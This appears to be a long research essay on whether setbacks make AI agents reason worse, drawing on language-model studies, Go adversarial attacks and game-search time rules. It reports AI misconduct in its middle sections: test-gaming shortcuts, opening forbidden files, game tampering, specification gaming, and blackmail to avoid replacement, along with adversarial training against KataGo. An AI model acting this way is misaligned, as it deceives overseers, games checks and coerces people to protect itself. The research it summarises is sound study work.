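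Long tasks often go wrong even when setbacks don't make an agent reason worse. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Tilt would require the error rate to rise after a mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) looked for such a rise in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. An answer counted as correct if it followed from the previous total, so an old error didn't automatically make the next answer wrong. The team then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns at a chosen rate and measured accuracy on turn 100.

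The more planted errors the record of earlier turns contained, the less accurate the models became. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the largest models, were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free record, but they also got worse as the number of planted errors increased. Removing earlier turns from the context reduced the effect.

This is the closest published equivalent of the fresh-start test, because it changes the history and keeps the next step the same. But it leaves out an important part of tilt, because the model is never told that its earlier answers were wrong. It makes more errors after reading a record full of them, while an agent whose value estimate collapses has learned that its prospects are worse than it had estimated. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the errors continue because training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation, and another wrong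 sum is more likely after many wrong sums.

The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers.

The model can easily ignore the past in this task because it needs only the word list and the last total from the record. But an agent playing a game or fixing a program has to use what it has already tried. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) repeats the finding about reasoning models, but also cites work by Laban and colleagues in which models that took a wrong turn in a conversation did not recover. The Qwen3 result is therefore good evidence that reasoning models can avoid copying old errors, but weaker evidence that they cope well with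 setbacks in general.

### Agent Panic

The best-known account of something like tilt in a language-model agent comes from *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models of that name. An appendix describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue, a game in which the player leads a party of creatures through battles, caves and mazes. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the software that connected the model to the game. The software included a tool called pathfinder, a separate instance of Gemini instructed to plan routes.

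The appendix uses the term "Agent Panic" for the model's behavior when its party was running low on health or on power points, which limit how often a creature can use each move. The model repeatedly wrote that it had to heal the party immediately or escape from the dungeon, and its reasoning got visibly worse. For stretches of the game it stopped using pathfinder altogether. This happened often enough that livestream viewers noticed when it was under way.

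The appendix reports, from observation of playthroughs, that the panic "appears to correlate" with worse reasoning, but it gives no counts and describes no experiment. Low health probably often coincided with being deep in a dungeon, where finding a route is harder anyway. The danger also lasted as long as the panic did, so the model may have been responding to its current situation rather than to the setback that caused it. A simple test would be to give a fresh copy of the model the same position and low health, but no record of how the party got there, and see whether it uses pathfinder.

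Some of the model's strangest decisions had a different cause. The appendix describes "context poisoning", in which false statements about the game entered the model's goals and summaries and could take a very long time to correct. This sometimes led the model to let its whole party faint instead of trying to walk out. Fainting returns the player to a healing centre but costs half their money. False information about the game could lead a model to do this without any panic, though a spectator might take it for despair.

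Gemini also responded well to some setbacks. After losing to Misty, one of the game's main opponents, it spent more than 24 hours training two creatures suited to beating her, and won the rematch. Another time, an unintended effect of Zhang's software trapped it on a road. It tried one escape after another for four hours before thinking of a flying move that players don't normally use for this purpose. These are anecdotes too, but they make it unlikely that failure alone was enough to make the model play worse.

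*PokeLLMon* (2024) reports a similar problem in an earlier Pokémon agent, which kept swapping its creatures on consecutive turns to avoid fighting a powerful opponent. The paper calls this "panic switching". The trigger was the opponent's strength, so this isn't evidence of tilt in the sense used here. But the switching was worse when the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasoned before it acted, and its panic appeared in that reasoning. Reasoning at length evidently doesn't always protect an agent, even though it protected Qwen3 from planted errors.

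### The "desperate" direction in Claude

Someone watching an agent from the outside can't tell whether words such as "I must escape" are connected to its next decision. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, where they work.

The team began with 171 words for emotions, including "desperate" and "calm". For each word, Claude wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, 12 on each of 100 topics. The team fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the text at each stage of processing. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed the main patterns found in emotionally neutral text. This gave each emotion a direction in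 the space of possible activations. The further the model's activations lie along the "desperate" direction, the more strongly they represent desperation.

These directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, and only the dose changed between versions. As the dose became dangerous, activity rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction.

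Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes a task in which Claude had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Claude's first solution was correct but too slow. The "desperate" direction was weakly active during this attempt, rose after each failure, and spiked when Claude considered cheating. Claude then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property, and it wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The direction's activity fell once the tests passed.

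To test whether the direction affected behaviour, the team used steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model works. On similar impossible tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

A second experiment showed the same pattern. Claude played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone.

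The tone of the model's writing did not reliably predict what it would do. When the team reduced "calm", Claude cheated and wrote outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", it cheated about as often, but its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A monitor that checked only for panicky language would miss such cases.

*Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state*, a LessWrong post, reports a similar effect in Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model from Google. When facing shutdown, Gemma blackmailed an executive about two-thirds of the time. Steering the model along a direction from "calm" to "desperate" raised or lowered that rate, but steering along the direction that best revealed its decision did little to change it.

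These experiments show that activity along the "desperate" direction can change what a model does. The evidence that failure causes this activity is less direct, because the team observed only that the activity rose as failures accumulated. They also found that the directions mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is currently reading or writing, and they found no lasting mood stored in the model's activity. A failure could still affect decisions made much later, because the model can attend to its representations of earlier text.

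The experiments are also about cheating, and an agent can cheat without reasoning any worse. Noticing what the test lists had in common even took some skill. Because nobody could complete the tasks honestly, the experiments can't show whether desperation makes a model miss a good honest solution, which would be the equivalent of AlphaGo's bad moves.

### Tampering with the game

Chess is a closer parallel to the Go programs, because a language model can be in a losing position. In 2025, Bondarenko and colleagues reported that some reasoning models tampered with a chess game instead of playing on against a strong engine. *Winning at All Cost* (2025) found similar behaviour in tic-tac-toe, where some models altered the game in their favour. When their instructions stressed not losing, models often left the game to avoid moves that might lead to a loss.

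Models also cheat when they aren't losing, so cheating isn't necessarily a sign of desperation. In *CHEATBENCH*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine current agents play chess and Go against another model. Each agent started from a favourable position and had an opportunity to get outside help that an honest player wouldn't use. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to use it, GPT-6 Astra tried in 25% of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82%, and Grok 4.7 in all of them. A setback might still make cheating more common, but testing that would require games from both winning and losing positions.

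An earlier version of the chess test asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Cheating fell sharply after Phan and colleagues changed one sentence to ask agents to demonstrate their ability against other players. The first wording may have suggested that winning mattered more than playing fairly.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a range of tasks in which models could cheat by satisfying the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. Reinforcement learning for reasoning substantially increased cheating, and so did letting a model reason for longer. If cheating came from a breakdown in reasoning, more reasoning should have reduced it. The result fits better with the previous section's explanation that the agent pursues the objective its training rewarded.

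In one transcript, Claude Opus 5 cheated on a test of its abilities after repeated failures. It had to design a protein, and a program rejected seven of its designs in a row. The model then searched for a colleague's accepted designs, wrote that it shouldn't look at them, and opened the file in its next action. The rejections gave it a practical reason to look elsewhere, since its own designs weren't working, so this transcript alone can't show whether it also gave in as a person might after repeated disappointment.

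### An emotion or a familiar story

A less psychological explanation is that a language model may cheat after repeated failures simply because text about repeated failure tends to continue that way. Models learn from human writing, in which people who keep failing as a deadline approaches often cut corners.

Peiris (2026) develops a version of this reading in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*. On this account, the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as an agent running out of options, and does what usually follows. People describe these situations in emotional language, so the "desperate" direction captures part of that representation. Steering along the direction works to some extent because it is correlated with the situation representation, which drives the behaviour.

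Anthropic also traces these directions to human writing and compares the model to an actor playing a character. The disagreement is about whether the representation of desperation causes the behaviour or only accompanies its cause.

Peiris draws on Anthropic's published tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one, the model was asked to prove something unprovable. Activity along the "desperate" direction rose during its honest attempts and fell when it settled for a trivial trick. Activity along directions for hope and satisfaction rose as it confidently presented the wrong result. Peiris finds this odd if the directions track emotions, because the model had achieved nothing. But a person who wrongly believed the problem was solved would also feel relieved, so the episode is only weak evidence against that idea.

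Negative emotions do not always seem to make models behave worse. In tests where Mythos Preview could take destructive actions, steering it towards positive emotions made such actions more common, while steering it towards negative ones made it pause to reason. Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed more often when they reduced activity along the "nervous" direction. Some of the unpleasant directions seem to make a model more careful, whatever they represent.

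Two other papers question how much the directions reveal. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) tried to detect emotions in online comments using static word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. The vectors scored about 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Removing every comment that named an emotion lowered the score by only about 0.01. A direction that responds to desperate stories is therefore weak evidence that a model has anything like desperation, so the argument depends mostly on the steering experiments.

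*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that emotions in animals reorganise how the brain works, for example by narrowing attention and speeding up decisions, and that Claude's emotion representations do not. If so, Claude lacks the most obvious mechanism by which a setback could make it reason worse. When Gemini forgot its pathfinder, it looked rather like narrowed attention, but nobody has reported what was happening inside that model.

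If a record of failures makes a model reason worse than it otherwise would, that is still tilt, whether it happens through a representation of desperation or a habit of continuing stories in a familiar way. The difference matters more for prevention. If desperation is only a by-product, steering a model towards calm may change its tone but leave its decisions much the same.

Peiris proposes separating the two readings with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity down into many narrow features. Researchers could apply them to tasks that a model kept failing. If features associated with cheating become active before the "desperate" direction rises, or at the same time, desperation is probably not the cause of the cheating. Peiris also suggests measuring the emotion directions in episodes where Mythos Preview hid what it had done. If the emotion directions stay flat while features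 for concealment are strongly active, a model can misbehave in ways that those directions don't capture.

Neither proposal measures whether a setback makes a model reason worse. Testing this requires tasks with an honest solution that is hard to find, and different records of the same failures. One record would contain the model's own failed attempts. Another would replace them with a short note listing the same approaches and explaining why each one fails. If the model solves fewer tasks after reading its own attempts, even when the two records are equally long, the way it learned of the failures has hurt its performance, since the information is the same. A third record would keep the attempts but rewrite any agitated comments in a neutral tone. If that removes the difference, the model was probably continuing in the style of the text it had read. Researchers could also hold the "desperate"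 direction at its starting level while the failures accumulate. If the model then solves as many tasks as it does with the note, the rise in that direction contributed to the decline.

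## Whether more search or more training prevents the collapse

If the search causes a collapse in Go, more visits should help. If the cause is a value head that misjudges a kind of position, training on positions of that kind should help. The gambling view explains only the moves after the collapse, so it can't be used to predict the collapse itself. Researchers have tried both remedies on KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups, and both work up to a point.

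### From no search to ten million visits

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang and colleagues trained their ring attacker against a version of KataGo with an extra rule that stopped it from losing by passing too early. The attacker won all 1,048 games against this version without search, and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting the team rates as much stronger than the best humans.

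Ordinary KataGo, without the extra rule, lost 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at one million visits, and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The last two figures could each easily be off by ten points because they come from only 50 games, but the loss rate clearly falls with more search. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

KataGo gained about 460 Elo points against the attacker from 2,400 times as much search, or roughly 40 points per doubling. According to KataGo's training site, doubling its speed may be worth 150 to 250 points in games between KataGo networks. That estimate comes from much smaller searches, and the benefit of extra search usually shrinks as searches grow. Even so, extra search seems to have improved KataGo's ordinary play much more than its resistance to the attack.

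The attacker's lower win rate doesn't prove that KataGo judged rings more accurately. The attacker chose its moves as if KataGo played without search, an approximation that gets worse as KataGo searches more. An older version of the attacker won all its test games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly. KataGo might also form fewer rings when it searches more.

More search helps KataGo judge rings. A Go expert on the team chose ten positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, each the last point at which it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of them at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000, seven at 250,000 and eight at 500,000.

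But those games came from the older attacker, which had trained against searches of at most 256 visits. The final attacker had trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. When it beat KataGo at ten million visits, the capture came about eight moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with six at the low setting. The team also had KataGo search for a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at one million. It still chose a losing move in all five.

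### Why extra visits help so slowly

To correct the estimate, the search has to reach positions after the capture. But the network that misevaluates the ring also gives low priors to the moves that attack or save it, so most visits go to other moves.

If the capture is six moves away and only one visit in ten follows the critical line at each move, one visit in a million reaches the capture. Seeing one move further takes ten times as much search, so an attacker can cancel out a hundredfold increase by setting a trap two moves deeper. In a real search, visits shift towards the critical line once it starts to score well for the attacker, but that may not happen until some visits reach the capture.

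Shallow traps are much easier to find. Wang's earlier attack tricked KataGo into passing too soon, and to avoid it KataGo only had to look at what happened if both sides passed. The attack won all 160 test games when KataGo played without search, but only 15.3% when KataGo used eight visits. An attacker that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 87.8% at eight visits, but only 8% at 16. At 32 visits or more, the trick no longer worked.

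Training can improve both the value estimate and the efficiency of the search. If training raises the prior of a neglected move from 2% to 8%, the search needs only about a sixteenth as many visits before it tries the move a second time. An experiment that changes only the network therefore can't distinguish a bad evaluation from a badly directed search.

### AlphaGo's mistake, corrected

AlphaGo reportedly answered Lee Sedol's move 78 correctly by the time of Aja Huang's talk, three months after the match. The forum user yoyoma, whose notes on the talk are in wineandgolover's thread, inferred that DeepMind had mostly trained the program more. That would fit the view that the evaluation was at fault. But the newer version may also have searched differently, and the notes don't describe a test that changed only the training.

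KataGo also keeps its lead in this position, but AI Sensei's review gives no figures, so it doesn't show how much search KataGo needed.

We can infer little about other blind spots from either result, because a program can learn the right answer to a famous position and still be just as likely to collapse in one that nobody has looked at. KataGo could handle AlphaGo's position in January 2020, yet a stronger KataGo network from 2022 lost nearly every game to the ring attack.

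### Training on rings

From December 2022, KataGo's developers addressed the weakness more deliberately by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. Wu chose the positions by hand and added sets of similar ones, such as the same group with different numbers of empty points beside it. Two months later, he reported in a comment on *Go has been un-solved* that the network's predictions had shifted dramatically for many ring positions.

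By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also looked inside an earlier retrained network. Breaking a ring on the board had strongly changed a few groups of values in one of the network's later layers, and retraining changed the same groups in a similar way. This suggests that retraining changed how the network judged rings, although the original error may have arisen in an earlier layer.

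Retraining the networks did not protect them after the original attacker was trained further against them. The attacker then won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, in a slightly different way.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was KataGo's own training on ring positions, which by then had continued for more than twice as long. The second was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, the defender learned to beat the latest attacker, then the attacker learned to beat the new defender. The defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, so that it kept its general strength. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer.

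The team then trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring and gift positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
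| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, by the same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack exploits a different blind spot. KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. But in this position the recapture would repeat an earlier board, which the rules forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids. But the rule hardly ever changes the best move, so the network learns little from ordinary games about when it matters. The trap is only a few moves deep, and more search weakens this attack faster than it weakens the ring attacks.

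In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues responded with the attacker that won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. It used a larger, oblong ring. The differences between the rings matter little to a human defender. A human expert carried out several of the attacks by hand.

### A known attack and the next one

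Defending against an existing attack takes little computing power. In the arms race, each new defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the attacker it trained on, and the final defender beat all the earlier attackers. Training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. But the final attacker used only 26% of the computing power that had gone into the final defender, and the separately trained attacker used less than 5%.

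The defences did make attacks harder. Even with further training, the separately trained attacker won no more than 4% of its games against the final defender at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attacker eventually won about 97% against undefended KataGo at that setting. At low search settings, however, the separately trained attacker learned to beat the final defender sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat undefended KataGo.

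Extra search also seems to work better on a retrained network. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same project by the research organisation FAR AI, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Undefended KataGo still lost 82% of its games at one million visits. Retraining may raise the priors of the moves that save a ring, so the search finds them sooner. But the attackers were different, and some may have had less practice against large searches. The 56% and 42% results at 65,536 visits show that combining retraining with more search isn't reliable either.

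Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and they suggest looking for ways to find new attacks with less compute. Wang and colleagues had also thought that much more training might make attacks on KataGo require too much compute.

In an interview published by Go Magic, Wu says he still considers the problem unsolved because rings can vary in so many ways. The groups inside and outside may have different numbers of empty points beside them, their eyes may differ in size, and several groups may be fighting at once, sometimes with a ko. Each feature multiplies the number of cases, so a network that has learned thousands of them can still fail on a new combination.

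Wu had a similar experience when he used KataGo to study openings on a 9×9 board, where it kept finding refutations of its own moves. He trained a network on that board size alone for a few more months, including on many of the positions it had misjudged. The network improved a great deal, but he still found many lines with questionable evaluations. A full board has more than four times as many points, so adding examples to cover every kind of difficult position there looks much harder.

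Based on the evidence so far, training can correct an agent's errors in a particular position, or against a particular style of attack, once someone has found them, but nobody has shown that it can correct them across the whole class of ring positions.

### KataGo since 2024

KataGo has changed considerably since Tseng's tests. The first network in a larger series appeared in May 2024, around the same time as the last network attacked in those tests. KataGo's update log lists a strong network trained with a new optimisation method in March 2026, then a very strong, larger one in April 2026, which now also generates self-play games. KataGo has since released a transformer-based network design. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* reports that this design gives stronger analysis with the same number of playouts and misreads fewer complicated fights.

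None of these announcements reports a test against newly trained attackers, and there seems to be no published attack on the 2026 networks. These networks may be more resistant because they are stronger and KataGo's training data now contains many rings. But the change to transformers is weak evidence of greater resistance, since the program with a vision transformer also lost to a ring attack.

The search has changed too. The release notes for KataGo version 1.16.4 describe an experimental memory for blind spots, which is off by default. If a user steps forward through a variation until KataGo finds a strong move it had missed, and then steps back to an earlier position, the search is much more likely to find that move there as well. This could help someone analysing a game trace a collapse back to the original error. It is less useful during a game, because the program can't step forward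 along the critical line until the opponent has played it.

### Strength and resistance to attack

KataGo's rising rating doesn't show whether its blind spots have become rarer. The ratings come from about two million games between KataGo networks, and ring attacks are so rare in those games that a network could gain hundreds of points while remaining just as easy to exploit.

A stronger program can be easier to exploit. Partway through its training, Wang's attacker was beating later KataGo networks without search, while its win rate against a much earlier and weaker network was falling. The team's Go expert thought this was because the weaker network made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was far ahead, some of which happened to save the group under attack. The stronger networks played elsewhere to gain more points.

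*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) compared strength with resistance to attack more directly. Legends of Code and Magic is a card game designed for AI competitions, in which players cannot see each other's hands. ByteRL, the game's champion program, plays from its network without search. Rubin's agent considers whole turns in advance, samples hands and decks that the opponent might have, and averages a value network's scores across them.

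One version of Rubin's agent was almost equal in strength to ByteRL, winning 50.5% of their games. Rubin then trained attackers against frozen copies of each program. The attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL but only 61.9% against the search agent with 16 sampled hands and decks, a difference that was not visible in the head-to-head results.

Those figures aren't fully comparable. The agent that matched ByteRL used 64 samples and didn't know its opponent's deck, while the one that faced the attacker used 16 and did know it. The 28 points may reflect the network as well as the search, because Rubin's agent used a different network from ByteRL's and Rubin didn't report an attack on that network without search. When the agent used 64 samples instead of 16, the attacker's win rate rose to 69.3%. More search therefore didn't improve resistance in this case, although the difference could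 be due to chance variation between the attackers' training runs.

An agent's rating measures its average results against opponents who mostly reach ordinary positions, so it doesn't show how easily someone can make the agent collapse. To measure that, researchers have to train an attacker against the agent, and to compare agents fairly, they also have to give every attacker the same computing budget. Even then, an attacker's low win rate might only mean that it failed to find a weakness that exists.

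### Crossing search with retraining

The published tests on KataGo were designed to beat it, so they don't separate the effects of search and training. A more informative experiment would vary both. KataGo's public archive contains networks of the same size from before and after the ring training began. Researchers could run one of each on the same positions at, for example, 1,000, 30,000 and one million visits per move. Each position would need to contain a ring that neither network had trained on and still have a winning move available.

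If the network's judgment is the main problem, retraining should help at every search setting, and most at the lowest. If the search is the main problem, more visits should help both networks by about the same amount. If retraining helps mainly by directing the search, the retrained network should improve much faster than the original as visits increase. The figures from Tseng's project would fit the last result, but they involve different attackers, a difference that testing both networks on the same positions and settings would remove.

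The experiment should score the moves after the collapse separately. In most of the ring games, KataGo is so far behind after the capture that its later moves can't be informative. Researchers could give KataGo enough komi that it still has about a 25% chance of winning after losing the ring. They could then compare each of its next 20 moves with the move chosen by a much longer search, and play out the resulting positions many times to check the estimates.

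If the weak moves come from unfamiliar shapes left on the board, the retrained network should play better after the capture at every search setting. If they come from a search that can't rank losing moves or keeps postponing a loss, extra search visits should help both networks. If they are sensible gambles, they should persist despite more search and retraining, and KataGo should still win about a quarter of the games.

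## What helps an agent play on after it learns it was wrong

Neither more search nor more training has reliably prevented collapses in Go, so anyone who builds a strong agent should plan for some. To recover, the agent has to detect that its estimate has dropped, spend longer on the position, decide how much of its earlier work to keep, and plan again. Researchers have tested each of these steps separately, mostly on agents facing other problems, such as a maze whose gaps have moved or an unexpected bet in poker.

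### Spending more time when the score drops

A program with a fixed amount of time for the whole game has to divide it among its moves. The simplest rule is to divide the remaining time by the expected number of moves left. Many programs then search longer when something looks wrong.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched for longer when the score of its best move dropped sharply. Before each search, it set a normal time limit of roughly an equal share of the time left and a panic limit of about a third of all the time left. It searched to one depth, then started again one level deeper. If the score of its best move fell by 15 points or more on its internal scale from one depth to the next, it searched past the normal limit until it found a move within 15 points of the old score, finished the current depth, or reached the panic limit.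 Deep Blue often went past the normal limit, but it used all of its panic time only once in the 1997 match.

Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program, also compares its score with the one from its previous turn. One version of its code multiplies the planned time by:

(11.4 + 2.04·d₁ + 0.97·d₂) / 100

Here d₁ is the fall in the score since the previous turn, and d₂ is the fall since four search depths earlier, both in the program's internal units. The code keeps the result between 0.58 and 1.68. A steady score gives the minimum, and a fall of about 52 units on both measures gives the maximum, which is nearly three times as much thinking time. Of all the rules described here, this one is closest to a response to a collapse, because it depends on the fall and not on how low the score is. A program whose score has been low but steady for 30 moves gets no extra time from it. Stockfish also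 searches longer when its best move keeps changing.

Tree-search programs can use finer signals, because they keep a visit count and an average for every move. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, describe how the Go program Pachi can double its planned time for a move if any of three conditions holds:

- The average win rate of the best move differs by more than 0.02 from that of the opponent's best reply to it.
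- The best move has had less than 2.5 times as many playouts as the second-best.
- The move with the most playouts isn't the one with the highest win rate.

The first condition can give early warning of a collapse. Suppose a move averages 0.60, but the opponent's strongest reply leaves the program with only 0.35. The search has found the refutation, but the move's average doesn't yet reflect it. Pachi would keep searching, so the average has time to fall before the program chooses a move.

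These rules raised Pachi's rating by up to 80 Elo points in fast games, enough to win about 61% of games against an otherwise equal opponent. However, the conditions for extra time were met very often, so most of that time probably went to ordinary difficult decisions.

### What the extra time is worth

Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, tested several time rules separately. One of them, BEHIND, extends the search if the best move's win rate is below a threshold when the normal time runs out. The argument for it is that a losing player might still find a way to recover and has little reason to save time for later. Another rule, UNST (for "unstable"), is the same as Pachi's third condition.

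They tested the rules in Go on a 13×13 board and in four smaller games, including Breakthrough, a race between two rows of pawn-like pieces, and Catch the Lion, a small version of Japanese chess. Each version played 5,000 games. In Go the opponent was GNU Go, which the program beat 25.5% of the time without either rule. In the other games the opponent was the same program without the rule, so a 50% win rate means the rule gave no benefit.

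A rule that extends searches also moves time from late in the game to early on, which can help by itself. To check this, Baier and Winands measured the program's average search time for each turn under each rule. They then built a control that always used those times, whether or not the rule's condition was met.

| Game | BEHIND | Control for BEHIND | UNST | Control for UNST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
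| Connect Four | 55.8% | 55.3% | 54.9% | 50.8% |
| Breakthrough | 50.2% | not tested | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| Othello | 49.2% | not tested | 53.1% | 48.9% |
| Catch the Lion | 51.6% | not tested | 56.4% | 51.3% |
| Go, 13×13 | 29.9% | 31.3% | 33.6% | 32.6% |

BEHIND helped only in Connect Four and Go, and the control did about as well in both. The best threshold in these two games was a win rate of 60%, so the program extended nearly every search in the opening, when neither side was ahead. In Go, thresholds of 50% or less didn't help. The results therefore don't support the idea that losing is a reason to think longer.

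UNST helped in all five games. In the four smaller games, the control for UNST brought no improvement, so UNST was selecting positions where more time helped. In Go, most of UNST's benefit came from moving time to the opening.

UNST is also the better rule for the moves just after a surprise, because a refuted move can keep the most visits long after its average value has fallen below another move's. But the 2016 version of AlphaGo used a version of this rule, and searching longer than usual on move 87 apparently didn't help it.

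Extra thinking time late in the game helps in some games but not in others. In another test, Baier and Winands cut one player's time from a second per move to a tenth of a second, starting ten turns before the usual end of the game. This made no measurable difference in Connect Four or Othello, where the player still won 49% of games. In Go it won only 38.4%, in Breakthrough 36.6% and in Catch the Lion 31.4%. Baier and Winands think this is because Breakthrough and Catch the Lion have traps until the end, so a losing player can still use extra time to set one. A Go program whose estimate collapses mid-game should therefore have good uses for its time, provided that its search can find them.

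All of these rules depend on numbers from the search itself, so none of them helps while a blind spot keeps those numbers high. Some time rules would make matters worse. Pachi stops searching early when it estimates its chance of winning at 90% or more, and KataGo typically put its chances above 99% until just before it lost a ring-shaped group. A program with KataGo's blind spot and Pachi's rule would cut its search short on the moves where it was in danger. More time might not have been enough, since even a billion visits didn't save KataGo in some ring positions.

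Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195*, a developers' note on time management, describes a rule that adds more search after a surprise without needing to detect a drop in the value estimate. The program aims for the same total number of positions in its search tree on every move, including those kept from the previous turn. If the target is 100,000, the program might keep 60,000 positions after an expected reply and add 40,000. After a surprise, it might keep only 500 and add 99,500.

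This would have given AlphaGo extra time at move 79, where it may have answered an unexpected move too quickly. But inherited positions count in full, even if most belong to a line that has just failed. The developers wondered whether aiming for a fixed number of visits to the best move would be better.

### Keeping or discarding the old search tree

After its value estimate suddenly collapses, an agent could discard its search tree and start again. This removes old averages that still favour a refuted move, but it also discards useful work, which may include the refutation itself.

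A fresh search uses the same network, so if the value head wrongly rates a group as safe, the new tree fills with the same wrong scores and the search has to find the refutation again. Starting over only fixes visit counts that lag behind the evidence.

A compromise is to keep the tree but give it less weight. In the earlier example, the program needed about 40,000 new visits to abandon a refuted move that had 10,000 inherited visits. If it counted each inherited visit as a tenth of a visit, it would need only about 4,000. But it would also discount the correct parts of the tree. The best weight would depend on how much of the old search was wrong, and the program doesn't have that information.

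The video-game experiments described earlier supported keeping part of the tree during ordinary play. The best evidence on agents whose network has become wrong comes from tests in a set of small mazes.

### A maze with its gaps moved

In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero-style agents on one maze and tested them on others. Each maze was an 8×8 grid with the start in the top left corner and the goal in the bottom right. Two horizontal walls crossed the grid, each with a gap on the left or the right. The training maze had its gaps on opposite sides, and the test mazes had one or both gaps moved.

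During the test, each agent's search used the correct new map, but its network was out of date and gave high values and priors to routes that now ended at a wall. A Go program has a similar problem when it uses the correct rules but evaluates a position wrongly.

Tamassia and Böhmer use the example of a closed door to explain why the search corrects such errors so slowly. An agent learned in training that the door was open, and its network still assigns a high value to the square in front of the door. When the agent walks into the closed door, it stays where it was and loses a step, but receives no other penalty. Only the discount lowers the estimate, by multiplying the reward by 0.95 for every step the agent takes.

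Suppose the network values the square by the door at 0.60 and the start of the correct route at 0.30. The search would have to simulate bumping into the door 14 times in a row before the latest score fell below 0.30. Because the search averages its scores, the average would take about 30 visits to fall that far. A search limited to a few dozen visits could use all of them at the door.

Their method, Extra-Deep Planning, makes three changes to AlphaZero's search:

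- **Greedy selection.** The constant C in the selection rule is 0, which removes the bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits. The search always follows the move with the best average so far.
- **Tree reuse.** After each real step, the agent keeps the part of the tree that starts from its new position. If several parts do, it keeps the deepest.
- **Loop blocking.** If a move leads to a position that has already occurred on the same path through the tree, the search removes that move. Bumping into the door leaves the agent on the same square, so the search tries it once and never again.

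Exploring less can help when the world has changed, because AlphaZero's exploration follows the policy head, which is also out of date. Exploring all moves equally avoids this problem, but it spreads the visits over a wide, shallow tree that doesn't reach far enough to show which routes are blocked. A greedy search follows the route it rates highest until that route fails, then moves on to the next.

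The paper measures success by average discounted reward. An agent that reaches the goal in 14 steps, the fewest possible on this grid, scores 0.49. One that takes 28 steps scores 0.24, and one that hasn't arrived after 100 steps scores 0. Each result is an average over ten trained networks with ten test runs each.

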